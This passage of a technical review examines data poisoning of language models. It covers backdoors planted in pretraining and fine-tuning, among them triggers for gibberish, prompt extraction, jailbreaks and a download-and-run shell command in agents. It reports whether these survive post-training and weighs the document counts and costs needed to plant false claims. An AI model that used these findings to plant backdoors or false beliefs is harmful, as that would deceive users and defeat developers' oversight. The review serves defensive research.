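The power law is consistent with the finding about 250 documents because the law describes average quality on ordinary text, where a backdoor's trigger almost never appears. If the power law held at very low poisoning rates, reducing the poison from 0.1 to 0.00016 percent would cut the general damage by a factor of 625 with an exponent of 1, and by about 390,000 with an exponent of 2. A test of overall quality would therefore be very unlikely to reveal a backdoor planted with 250 documents, which changes the output only after its trigger.

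A large dataset therefore protects better against general damage than against a simple backdoor. Neither result shows how many documents it takes to make a model repeat a false claim to every user. Such a claim has no trigger to set it apart and may compete with honest text on the same subject. Graf and colleagues found that planted opinions had more effect at higher poison rates, so an assessor shouldn't assume 250 documents would be enough.

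## Checking whether a hidden behaviour survives later training

Poisoned pretraining data is useful to an attacker only if its effect survives post-training, which happens before the developer releases the model. The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with about 250 documents never went through post-training, so their result doesn't show whether a finished chatbot would still have it.

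### Why post-training might erase a backdoor

Post-training adjusts the same weights that hold the planted behaviour. An adjustment that improves the model's ordinary answers may happen to weaken the link between the trigger and the behaviour. Thousands of such adjustments could remove the backdoor without the developer knowing it existed. Fine-tuning also teaches the model a new way to respond to whole classes of input, such as requests for help, and this could replace what the poison taught it.

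Clean post-training data doesn't contain the trigger, so the model rarely produces the planted behaviour during training. Training therefore includes no examples that contradict the behaviour and no low scores that would discourage it. This matters most in reinforcement learning, which scores only the answers the model generates.

To find out which effect is stronger, researchers pretrain one model on poisoned data and another on clean data, then give both the same clean post-training. They need four measurements:

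- the poisoned model's success rate with the trigger, to see whether the behaviour is still there
- the poisoned model's rate without the trigger, to see whether the behaviour stays hidden
- the clean model's rate with the trigger, to see how often the behaviour would happen anyway
- the poisoned model's rate before post-training, to see how much post-training removed

It is often hard to measure the rate of the hidden behaviour before post-training. A model fresh from pretraining continues text instead of answering requests, so it may fail a test written as a conversation for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

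### Backdoors inserted after pretraining

Much of the early concern came from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They fine-tuned models to contain backdoors, such as one that inserted security flaws into code after a trigger, and then gave them safety training. The backdoors largely survived. One model even inserted flaws slightly more often after reinforcement learning, perhaps because of noise or because it had become more capable.

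Zhang and colleagues, who ran the gibberish and printer-brand experiments, point out that Hubinger's team planted its backdoors with large amounts of malicious fine-tuning data. An attacker who can only publish on the web has no access to fine-tuning, and a behaviour learned from scattered web pages might be easier to remove.

Later work also found that post-training can remove most of a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when developers build on someone else's model. The researchers put a backdoor into three coding models so that a trigger would make the models send a file of credentials to an attacker. They then trained the models on clean programming tasks, as an unsuspecting developer would.

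| Parameters | Success before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. Each percentage comes from 100 prompts with one attempt each, so each one-point change in the last column represents a single prompt. When Zhan and colleagues placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, the largest model's rate doubled during reinforcement learning, from 6 to 12 percent. They don't know why, or whether the increase would happen again. More fine-tuning on the same data weakened the 7-billion-parameter model's backdoor further but didn't eliminate it.

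### Four behaviours planted during pretraining

Zhang and colleagues put their poison in the pretraining data instead. They trained a separate set of models for each attack, in five sizes from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. The poison made up 0.1 percent of the data, or 100 million tokens. They then post-trained the models with supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training, using public collections of helpful and safe answers.

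The researchers wrote the poisoned documents as chats because they wanted to affect how a finished chatbot responds. Every developer marks the turns of a conversation in its own way, and an outsider may not know which format a future model will use. The researchers therefore imitated the formats of five existing models, none of which matched the format they used in post-training.

| Planted behaviour | Measure of success | Result after post-training |
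|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Share of answers with a perplexity above 100 | Up to 100% |
| Repeating confidential instructions after a trigger | Share of the text repeated, best of up to ten tries | Better than a hand-written request to a clean model, except at the smallest size |
| Complying with harmful requests after a trigger | Share of unsafe answers | No measurable increase |
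| Favouring a brand or a false fact, with no trigger | Share of comparisons in which the planted answer was more probable | A consistent shift towards the planted answer |

Gibberish was the most durable behaviour. The researchers repeated this attack at lower poison rates, and 0.01 percent worked about as well as 0.1 percent. The lowest rate with a clear effect after post-training was 0.001 percent, or one million tokens. They didn't test lower rates for the other three behaviours, so the 0.001 percent figure applies only to the easiest attack.

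Users can often get a clean model to reveal its confidential instructions by asking in the right way, so this result is less dramatic than it may sound. The backdoor increases how much of that text an attacker can extract, and this increase grew as the attacker made more attempts.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) independently reproduced the gibberish and instruction-repeating backdoors in *Train Once, Answer All*. They planted both in a single training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, about 0.1 percent of which were poisoned. The same run included nine other experiments, and they found negligible interference between the experiments. Their reproduction makes it less likely that the original result depended on one team's setup.

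### Why the jailbreak failed

Zhang and colleagues have given two explanations for why the attack failed to make models comply with harmful requests. In the first version of their paper, from October 2024, they concluded that safety training had overwritten the backdoor. That would have been good news for developers and a direct contrast with *Sleeper Agents*.

The 2025 conference version withdraws this explanation. Even before safety training, the poisoned models couldn't reliably give a coherent answer to a harmful request. After post-training, the trigger still changed their output, but often into rambling text. The models had no working backdoor for safety training to remove, so the experiment can't show whether safety training would have removed one.

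The models may have been too weak to learn the behaviour. They were trained on about 5 percent of the data available for the original model of the same design. The largest averaged 51 percent on eight standard tests, compared with 63 percent for the fully trained original. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a more capable model might learn to comply if given enough poisoned data, and that 0.1 percent poisoned data may be too little.

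### How far planted preferences moved the models

For the attack without a trigger, the researchers prepared 50 comparisons between competing products and 50 factual comparisons. They chose the favoured product at random, but for facts they always favoured the wrong answer, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Everest. For each comparison, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write 50 questions with answers supporting each side. They used 40 to poison the model and kept the other ten for testing.

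After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The paper shows the increases only in a bar chart whose scale ends at 25 percentage points. Even a 25-point increase would mean that only a quarter of the test comparisons had changed.

This modest shift took a lot of text. The budget of 100 million tokens is about a million tokens per comparison, but the researchers had only 40 short exchanges about each. If they used the whole budget, each exchange must have appeared hundreds of times. In a real pipeline, deduplication might remove many of those copies, and the attacker would then need more varied examples to keep the same amount of poison.

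The test compared the probabilities of two prepared sentences, so it doesn't show how often a user would see the false answer. But false answers can appear in a model's output. In one published example, the largest model wrongly said that Texas is smaller than California and made up figures for their areas.

### Planting a command in an agent

An agent that runs the wrong command can give an attacker control of a computer, which is more serious than a chatbot producing gibberish. Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent run such commands. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that write shell commands. The post-training contained no poison and included supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

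The planted command downloads a program from the attacker's website and runs it. Because the attacker can replace the program at any time, one planted command could serve different purposes long after training.

The researchers compared two kinds of poisoned document. The first, a demonstration, is an imitation chat in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant responds with the command. The second is ordinary technical prose, such as a manual page or a forum answer, that states the rule connecting the trigger to the command. Stating the rule worked much better. In a model with 4 billion parameters and at a poison rate of 0.1 percent, it succeeded on 92.7 percent of prompts with one kind of trigger, compared with 3.2 percent for demonstrations.

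Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean conversations easily replaces a pattern of response but doesn't correct a rule the model has learned as a fact. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. The documents stating the rule also came in 50 styles, compared with only 20 for the demonstrations, so greater variety may explain part of the difference. Behaviour taught by demonstrations doesn't always fade, either. Zhang and colleagues used imitation chats to teach models to produce gibberish, and the behaviour lasted.

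The researchers also compared rare triggers with ordinary ones. A rare trigger is a string of characters that doesn't occur in normal text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page or a support ticket. An ordinary trigger is text that the victim's own requests are likely to contain. In this experiment it was any file path that included a particular company's name. An ordinary trigger is more dangerous because the attacker doesn't have to do anything after the model's release, and nothing in the user's request looks suspicious. The company-name trigger worked equally well with file paths that never appeared in the poisoned documents.

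### How 32 tries raise the success rate

The 92.7 percent figure counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries worked. The table shows results after all post-training, for documents that stated the rule and made up 0.1 percent of the training data. The percentages are averages over three training runs.

| Trigger | Parameters | At least one success in 32 tries | Lowest and highest run | Success on a single try |
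|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
| Rare | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

If every try at a prompt has the same chance *p* of success, then:

*chance of at least one success in 32 tries = 1 − (1 − p)^32*

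A backdoor that worked on just 1 percent of tries would score about 28 percent on this measure.

The formula would turn the rare trigger's 1.8 percent into 44 percent, far more than the 10.5 percent the researchers measured, so the successes must have been concentrated on a small group of prompts. The rare trigger never worked on about 90 percent of the prompts, and it worked on about one try in six on the rest. The ordinary trigger worked on more than half of the tries on prompts where it worked at all.

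Hu and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This fairly describes the risk to a company whose agents handle thousands of tasks. The single-try rate is a better guide to whether one particular task will go wrong, and it is still about one in two for the largest model with the ordinary trigger.

The researchers searched the agents' output for the command but didn't let the agents run it. In a sample of the outputs, a language model rated 98.5 percent of those from the ordinary trigger and 93.7 percent of those from the rare one as commands that would have worked.

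### How well the controls isolate the trigger

Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the command. After post-training, none of them produced it on 300 ordinary command-line requests. On the rare-trigger prompts with the trigger removed, they produced it in at most 0.06 percent of single tries. On the 32-try measure, the rate was up to 1.0 percent, which is the figure to compare with the rare trigger's 10.5 percent.

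Clean models never produced the command, with or without a trigger. This was almost certain, because they would have had to guess the attacker's web address. The check confirms that the command came from the poisoned data but doesn't show what triggered it.

For the ordinary trigger, Hu and colleagues report no test in which poisoned agents received the same requests with a different file path. Those requests were to set up software, and the published example is a request for a remote setup script, so the kind of task may have helped to produce the command. The tests of the rare trigger left out requests to download or install anything. The difference between 92.7 and 10.5 percent therefore reflects both the triggers and the tasks.

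Standard ability tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent with poisoned data and 58.3 percent without it. After post-training, poisoned agents chose the right first word of a command 67.2 percent of the time, compared with 64.6 percent for the clean agent. They matched the whole reference command 11.5 percent of the time, and the clean agent did so 11.9 percent of the time.

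### Post-training can also bring out a backdoor

In this experiment, the success rate rose during post-training. With the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's average success rate was 30.2 percent after pretraining and 92.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning. It then hardly changed, at 91.3 percent after preference training and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning.

The model scored low after pretraining, with a rate of just 1.3 percent in one of the three runs, probably because the test used a chat format that it didn't learn until fine-tuning. That score is a poor baseline, so the experiment can't show how much of the backdoor post-training erased. It does show that a developer who tested only the pretrained model could miss most of the danger.

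The steady results after fine-tuning agree with those of Zhan and colleagues, whose backdoors also changed little during reinforcement learning. The two studies differ on fine-tuning because Zhan and colleagues started with models that could already act as agents and had a fully working backdoor.

### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

Success rose with model size for both triggers, even though all three sizes trained on the same number of poisoned tokens. Hu and colleagues think larger models may be better at retaining a rarely seen association through later training, and they expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable.

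Other evidence doesn't show a general rule about model size. Zhang and colleagues found a clear advantage for larger models only in the attack on confidential instructions. In Zhan and colleagues' study, the 30-billion-parameter model kept less of its backdoor than the 7-billion-parameter one. For planted preferences, the larger models that Graf and colleagues trained also kept a smaller share of the effect after fine-tuning.

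Individual runs also vary widely. In an extra run with the rare trigger, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of 20.8 percent. It had trained on 40 billion tokens, 0.025 percent of them poisoned. None of the three main runs at that size got above 9.4 percent, although their data had four times the poison rate. The averages in the table are therefore rough. However, all five runs with only 250 poisoned documents had a success rate of zero after post-training.

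### What remains untested

Nobody has published a test of this kind on a model the size of a leading commercial one. The largest model that Hu and colleagues trained was only about seven times the size of the smallest. Keeping the poison rate at 0.1 percent would also be much harder at a larger scale. Their poisoned documents averaged about 200 tokens, so matching that rate in Olmo 3's data would take nearly 30 million such documents. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large models and check whether they survive. That would answer the question without a separate training run, but only the developers can do it.

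Commercial post-training is also more extensive. The largest agent's post-training took about 17 hours, and its reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks. Post-training the larger version of Olmo 3 took about nine days. These times also depend on the number of processors and the model's size, but a backdoor that survives 200 tasks might not survive a far longer and more varied programme.

Zhang and Hu's experiments also left out midtraining. A long clean stage might weaken a backdoor, as further clean training did in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but some planted documents might get into the midtraining data too. Bordt and Pawelczyk found signs that data seen late in pretraining has more influence on the final model, so poison in the midtraining data might be especially effective.

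Hu and colleagues planted only one fixed command and didn't test whether an agent could learn to write subtle security flaws suited to each program, which would be harder for a user to notice. The failed jailbreak suggests that behaviours that need a new, coherent response to each request may take more poisoned data or a more capable model.

Both teams also added their poison directly to training datasets that the developers had already filtered. Hu and colleagues argue that documents stating a rule in ordinary prose would be hard to filter out because they contain no imitation chats. But all roughly 500,000 documents had to contain a command pointing to the same web address. A developer would have a good chance of finding them by searching for commands that download and run programs and counting how often each address appeared.

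## Testing whether planted claims change what a model asserts

Trigger-free poisoning is the closest counterpart to propaganda on the web. Zhang and colleagues showed that it could change which of two prepared sentences a finished model prefers, but a change in what a model writes is harder to show.

### Competition from true documents

A false claim should be harder to plant than a backdoor because it usually competes with true documents on the same subject. Pretraining pushes a model's predictions towards the frequencies in its data. Suppose *F* documents complete a sentence with the false answer and *T* documents complete it with the true one. A model that matched those frequencies exactly would give the false answer a probability of:

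*F ÷ (F + T)*

With 250 false documents, the probability is one half if there are 250 true ones and 0.25 percent if there are 99,750. A rare trigger appears only in the attacker's documents, so *T* is zero and no true documents contradict the false ones.

If this is right, a larger dataset protects against false claims even where it doesn't protect against backdoors, because it usually holds more true text about each subject. The protection is weaker for subjects that few pages cover, such as which of two printers suits a small office, than for widely published facts like the height of Everest. Some languages also have little independent text. In Uyghur, state media supplies up to 17.8 percent of web data, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a dataset of 118 million state media articles.

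The formula is only a rough guide, since models also respond to wording and context. The most direct test would be to plant the same false documents in several pretraining runs and vary the number of true ones. The experiments so far have been less direct.

### Brand preferences in models trained from scratch

Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Olmo 3's dataset, using about 40 tokens per parameter. They tried to make the models favour Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first brand. They put 40 of these into the training data, repeated to reach the chosen poison rate, and kept 20 for testing. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour.

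In the test, a model scored a favourable answer against the same answer with the brand names swapped. The table shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned models preferred the planted brand than clean models of the same size did.

| Parameters | Before fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | Before fine-tuning, 0.1% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
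| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, even a little poison affected the largest model. Cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 reduced its shift only from 19.0 to 11.2 points. Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of its shift and the largest kept about 14 percent.

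The 2.6-point shift that remained in the largest model could be noise, since it equals about half a question on a 20-question test. The shift also no longer grew steadily with the poison rate, measuring 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points at the three rates.

Some of the planted texts labelled the speakers as a user and an assistant, some used "Q" and "A", and some had no labels. All three formats worked about equally well before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the unlabelled texts, which look most like ordinary blog comments, had no effect on the largest model (a shift of −0.3 points).

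The experiment also required heavy repetition. At 0.1 percent, the largest model's training data held about 52 million poisoned tokens. If the planted texts averaged 50 tokens, each of the 40 must have appeared about 26,000 times, and about 260 times even at the lowest rate. An attacker who wants to avoid such obvious copying would have to write far more versions, which might strengthen or weaken the attack.

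### What a likelihood comparison measures

Likelihood comparisons like this one can detect a shift that users never see. Suppose poisoning raises the probability of a pro-Boeing sentence from one in a billion to three in a billion, while the matching pro-Airbus sentence stays at two in a billion. The attack would count as a success on this test, even though the chatbot would almost never write either sentence and might instead write that both companies make good aircraft.

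The test can also miss a large change. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false statements about national capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In some cases, a poisoned model still ranked the true capital first and so passed the test. Among those cases for the smallest model, the clean version gave the true capital about 98 million times the per-token probability of the false one, while the poisoned version gave it only about 1.2 times.

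In three families of models, some written answers named the false capital even though the model ranked the true one as more likely. Tian and Rizoiu found no cases where a model ranked the false capital as more likely but named the true one. A likelihood comparison is therefore a useful sign that poison has affected the weights, but an assessor who wants to know what users will read has to collect written answers.

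### Varying the share of falsehood

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, came closer to testing competition between true and false text. They continued pretraining Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 well-known facts. Each text gave either the correct answer or a plausible wrong one, such as that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. The texts imitated news stories, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and other styles.

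| False share of the texts | Answers that gave the planted falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50 to 100 percent, but the detailed results reach that level only at 90 percent and above. With equal amounts of true and false text, the planted answer appeared in fewer than a third of responses. This may be because the models had already learned the correct answers in their original pretraining.

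Tian and Rizoiu's experiments with capitals fit the same pattern. They trained their two smallest models on 465 true statements about each targeted capital, along with either 500 or 1,000 false ones. Each model ranked the false capital first in 18 of 33 cases when trained with 500 false statements, and in every case with 1,000. If the formula is right, a ranking should flip at about the point where false statements outnumber true ones. But the models trained with 1,000 also saw twice as many false statements in total, so the ratio may not be the whole explanation.

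Churina and colleagues found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, although the models had presumably seen the common facts far more often. This counts against the simple account. Perhaps a wrong answer is easier to learn when it is a familiar word, but the sample of 52 facts is too small to settle this.

Both studies used far more concentrated poison than an outsider could arrange. The texts in *Layer of Truth* covered only the targeted facts, and false statements made up 21 to 35 percent of the training tokens in the tests with 500 and 1,000 false capitals. A developer would also have noticed something wrong with Churina and colleagues' models. Scores on a common-sense reasoning test fell sharply, and late in training some explanations broke down into repetition, despite the abstract's claim that overall performance didn't suffer.

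### Documents per false fact

Researchers planted a gibberish backdoor with 250 documents, but no comparable number has been established for planting a false claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, measured the effect of using more documents per false fact, but they wanted a model that would accept any false fact written in a marked part of its instructions, for use in safety testing.

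Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about 40 false facts, with 1, 10, 100 or 500 documents for each. They then put 80 different false facts in the instructions, one at a time, and checked whether the model's answers followed them. Without this training, the model followed them in 30 percent of its answers. Training with one document per fact raised this to 44 percent, 100 documents to 56 percent, and 500 documents to 57 percent. Excluding answers that cited the instructions as their source, the figures were 8, 21, 28 and 32 percent, respectively.

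The gains became small after 100 documents. However, the researchers measured how readily the model accepted a new claim they had just given it, and someone who plants web pages can't write a chatbot's instructions. The result therefore doesn't mean that 100 documents can plant a claim.

Sutradhar and Roger also trained 25 models directly, each on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. Those models used the fact in related tasks, and they defended it when challenged more often than the model that took its facts from the instructions. Ten thousand documents were enough in this experiment, but fewer might also work. No true documents were mixed in, and the models had already finished pretraining.

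### False medical claims in written text

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, added false medical articles to models' pretraining data and had people judge what the models wrote. They used the Pile, whose medical content comes mostly from PubMed, a collection of biomedical research, so the models also learned from many research papers that could counter the false articles. They generated 50,000 false articles with GPT-3.5, averaging 600 tokens each, for less than $100.

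In the main runs, Alber and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 31.4 billion tokens, with false articles making up 0.5 or 1 percent. They also trained 4-billion-parameter models on about 105 billion tokens. The models completed short openings, such as the name of a medicine followed by "risks". Reviewers with clinical knowledge rated hundreds of the resulting passages for potential harm without knowing which model produced each one.

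The poisoned models produced more harmful passages than the clean ones. The paper is best known for finding that this happened even when false articles made up only 0.001 percent of the training tokens. For a run of 105 billion tokens, that is about a million tokens, or roughly 1,700 articles of average length, which would cost less than $4 at the prices the researchers paid.

Having people read the models' output gives better evidence about users' exposure than comparing likelihoods. However, a harm rating covers any dangerous error, so a higher rate doesn't mean that the models repeated a claim an attacker had chosen. The models also had no post-training and continued text, as Graf and colleagues' models did before fine-tuning removed most of the planted preference.

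### A real rumour about bushfires

Tian and Rizoiu also worked with misinformation that people had actually spread. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The police had reported legal action against 183 people, but only 24 were charged with deliberately lighting fires.

The researchers continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 passages from the false posts, which made up 1.76 percent of the training tokens. They trained other copies of the model on corrected versions of the posts or on unrelated text. They then asked each model 12 questions about the fires, 10 of which didn't mention arson, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

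Models trained on false posts wrote about arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three for models trained on corrected posts and one for models trained on unrelated text. The false posts had the most effect on requests for a public briefing, where seven of nine answers included the false claim. Results varied between seeds, from two to eight of 12 answers, but the false posts had more effect than either control in every run.

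Only seven of the 15 false answers repeated the story's figure of 183 arrests, and others put the number at 13, 18 or 133. To find out why, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. Passages about "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in about 60 percent of answers, whether they gave the number as 24 or 183, while passages about charges never led to such claims. An auditor who searched the answers only for "183" would therefore miss many of the false ones.

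In this test, false text clearly changed how the model answered open questions. But the test covered only one rumour in one small model, immediately after training and with no fine-tuning afterwards.

### State media and a language with little competition

Waight and colleagues started with Llama 2, an open Meta model with 13 billion parameters and relatively little Chinese training data. They continued its pretraining on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted, then gave the model standard post-training in English and asked it political questions in Chinese.

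After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no change. For example, when asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it is, while the model trained on scripted news denied it and cited China's "people's democracy". Training on other Chinese news or ordinary Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable, but by less, so the language of the training text explains part of the shift.

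The effect may have lasted because Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text that could contradict the articles. The English post-training might also have left its Chinese answers largely unchanged. Graf and colleagues likewise expect languages with less text to be easier to saturate. The result can't be applied directly to an English claim about a subject that thousands of sites cover. Also, 6,400 articles fed to a model at the end of its training are likely to have more effect than the same articles scattered through a full pretraining run.

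### When a false answer affects a decision

A person may use a chatbot's answers to make a decision without ever asking about the planted fact. Tian and Rizoiu built a guessing game to test this with their false capitals:

1. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the planted one.
2. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities.
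3. A fixed rule picks the city that best matches the seven answers.

The rule can correct any single wrong answer, so it selects the planted capital only if the model gives several consistent false answers. The table shows four of the eight models, each trained with 1,000 false statements per targeted country. The control models were trained the same way, but with true statements.

| Model | Planted capital ranked first in a direct test | Planted capital picked in the game (control) | True capital picked in the game (control) |
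|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100.0% | 21.3% (6.9%) | 34.4% (56.5%) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4% | 2.8% (1.1%) | 88.4% (95.8%) |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6% | 13.4% (3.1%) | 61.7% (88.1%) |
| Kimi Linear, 48 billion | 95.8% | 6.4% (2.6%) | 78.9% (84.2%) |

The planted claims almost always worked on direct questions but had a much smaller effect on decisions. The rule's error correction explains only part of the difference. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model took the false side 42 percent of the time, compared with 27 to 29 percent for clean models.

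The poison also caused errors the attacker hadn't planned. Gemma picked the true capital 26 points less often than its control but the planted one only 10 points more often. Its other mistakes were cities unrelated to the planted claim, probably because a mixture of true and false answers can point to a third city. This makes the attack less useful to someone who wants a specific outcome, though the user still gets a wrong decision.

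Retraining the model on true statements didn't always undo the effects of the false ones. In one version of the experiment, false statements about the targeted capitals had replaced the true ones. After corrective training, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96 percent of direct comparisons, but they won the game only 10.8 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Clean models given the same corrective training won 88.4 percent of the time.

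When the false statements had only been added to the true ones, the corrected models still won 82.7 percent of their games. This case is closer to what outsiders can do, since they can add pages to the web but can't remove other people's. The severe result applies to a more powerful attacker, such as someone who can edit a dataset.

### Why preferences faded as models grew

In Graf and colleagues' experiment, larger models kept less of the planted preference after fine-tuning, but Hu and colleagues found that planted commands worked better in larger agents. Several differences between the experiments could explain why the effect of size differed.

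One difference between the experiments is the trigger. Clean post-training rarely changes a response that appears only in a narrow situation, while examples of balanced, helpful answers could change how a model handles every comparison between brands. The planted content also differed. Hu and colleagues point out that their agents only had to reproduce a fixed string. Larger models are generally better at memorising text, but favouring Boeing in response to a new question requires the model to apply a preference more widely.

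The design of the documents affected how strong the backdoor was. But it is a weaker explanation for the opposite trends, because Hu and colleagues report that success rose with size in every configuration they compared.

The post-training may matter more. Graf and colleagues used the same fine-tuning settings for all their models, including the size of each adjustment to the weights. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to larger models, so fine-tuning may have overwritten more in the larger ones. Hu and colleagues' post-training taught the models to write shell commands, the skill the backdoor needed. Tian and Rizoiu found that further training on text that left out the targeted countries didn't remove the false capitals, and in one test made them more common. Fading may therefore depend on whether the new examples resemble the test questions, since more training doesn't always cause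 it.

The measures also differ. Hu and colleagues' 32-try measure makes a weak effect look larger, but the agents' success on a single try also rose with size, so the choice of measure can't explain the trend. On the brand test, small differences are hard to distinguish from chance.

The trigger and the post-training seem the most likely explanations, but the evidence for each is indirect. The two sets of models also overlap in size only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues still found planted preferences after post-training in models with up to 7 billion parameters. To separate the explanations, researchers could plant a false claim and a backdoor in the same models, give them the same post-training, and count how often each appears in written answers.

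## Assessing fine-tuning data, human feedback and insider access

Poison in pretraining data has to survive post-training to affect the finished model, and some backdoors do. An attacker who can reach the post-training data avoids most of that problem. Each post-training example also has more influence because there are far fewer of them. Meta pretrained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, then taught it to follow instructions with 27,540 examples. A hundred planted examples would have made up about 0.4 percent of the instruction data.

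The obstacle for an attacker is getting access to the post-training data. Hu and colleagues assume that this data is usually private and safe, which is reasonable for a study of pretraining, but they didn't test it. According to *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), developers combine existing datasets, generate examples with other models or write them by hand. Each method gives someone access that could be used to poison the data.

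### Who can reach the data

- **Contractors** write example answers and rate the model's own. OpenAI hired about 40 of them for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT.
- **Contributors to public datasets** can add examples that developers later collect. Google's FLAN-PaLM combined more than a thousand open datasets.
- **Users** supply conversations and ratings. OpenAI and Anthropic may both train on consumer chats unless the user turns this off.
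- **Makers of other models** influence any developer that trains on those models' output.
- **Staff** can change the data directly.

People who contribute fine-tuning data don't all have the same power. A contractor may write both the question and the answer, whereas InstructGPT's users supplied questions that contractors then answered. A customer who pays to fine-tune a commercial model controls all the examples, but the result is a private copy that other customers never use.

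### Poisoned instructions

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early experiment in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten datasets of text-judging tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. They added poisoned examples to five of the datasets so that the models would judge any text favourably if it contained the name of a film character.

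They then gave the models negative texts containing the name, from 13 tasks that the training hadn't covered. After training on 100 mislabelled examples, the 3-billion-parameter model misjudged 92.8 percent of these texts. The training set held only about 5,000 examples, so the mislabelled ones made up roughly 2 percent of it.

The attack also worked when every label was correct, though less well. The researchers chose texts that mentioned the name often and were only just positive. A hundred of these caused errors on 55.6 percent of the test texts, and 400 caused errors on 77.6 percent. This version is closer to what a user can do when someone else writes the answers. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later attack that also changes only the instructions.

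A contributor to a single dataset may have less influence. In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make the name disrupt every kind of task, from translation to summarising, and trained the models on 756 tasks. When they put 756 poisoned examples into just two of those tasks, the name lowered scores on new tasks by 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 for a clean model. When they spread the same number of examples over 36 tasks, the name lowered scores by more than 42 points.

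### How much clean examples dilute the poison

These older models mostly gave short answers to narrow tasks. Souly and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished assistant from Meta. They fine-tuned it to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse the same kind of request without one. They varied the amount of ordinary training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

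They summarised the runs with a formula in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* is the number of poisoned examples:

*attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−(0.86^β))*

The table shows what it gives for two sizes of dataset.

| Poisoned examples | Success with 1,000 examples in all | Success with 100,000 in all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |

With 30 poisoned examples, making the dataset a hundred times larger lowers the success rate by only about four percentage points. The exact values matter less than the pattern, as with the Pythia formula.

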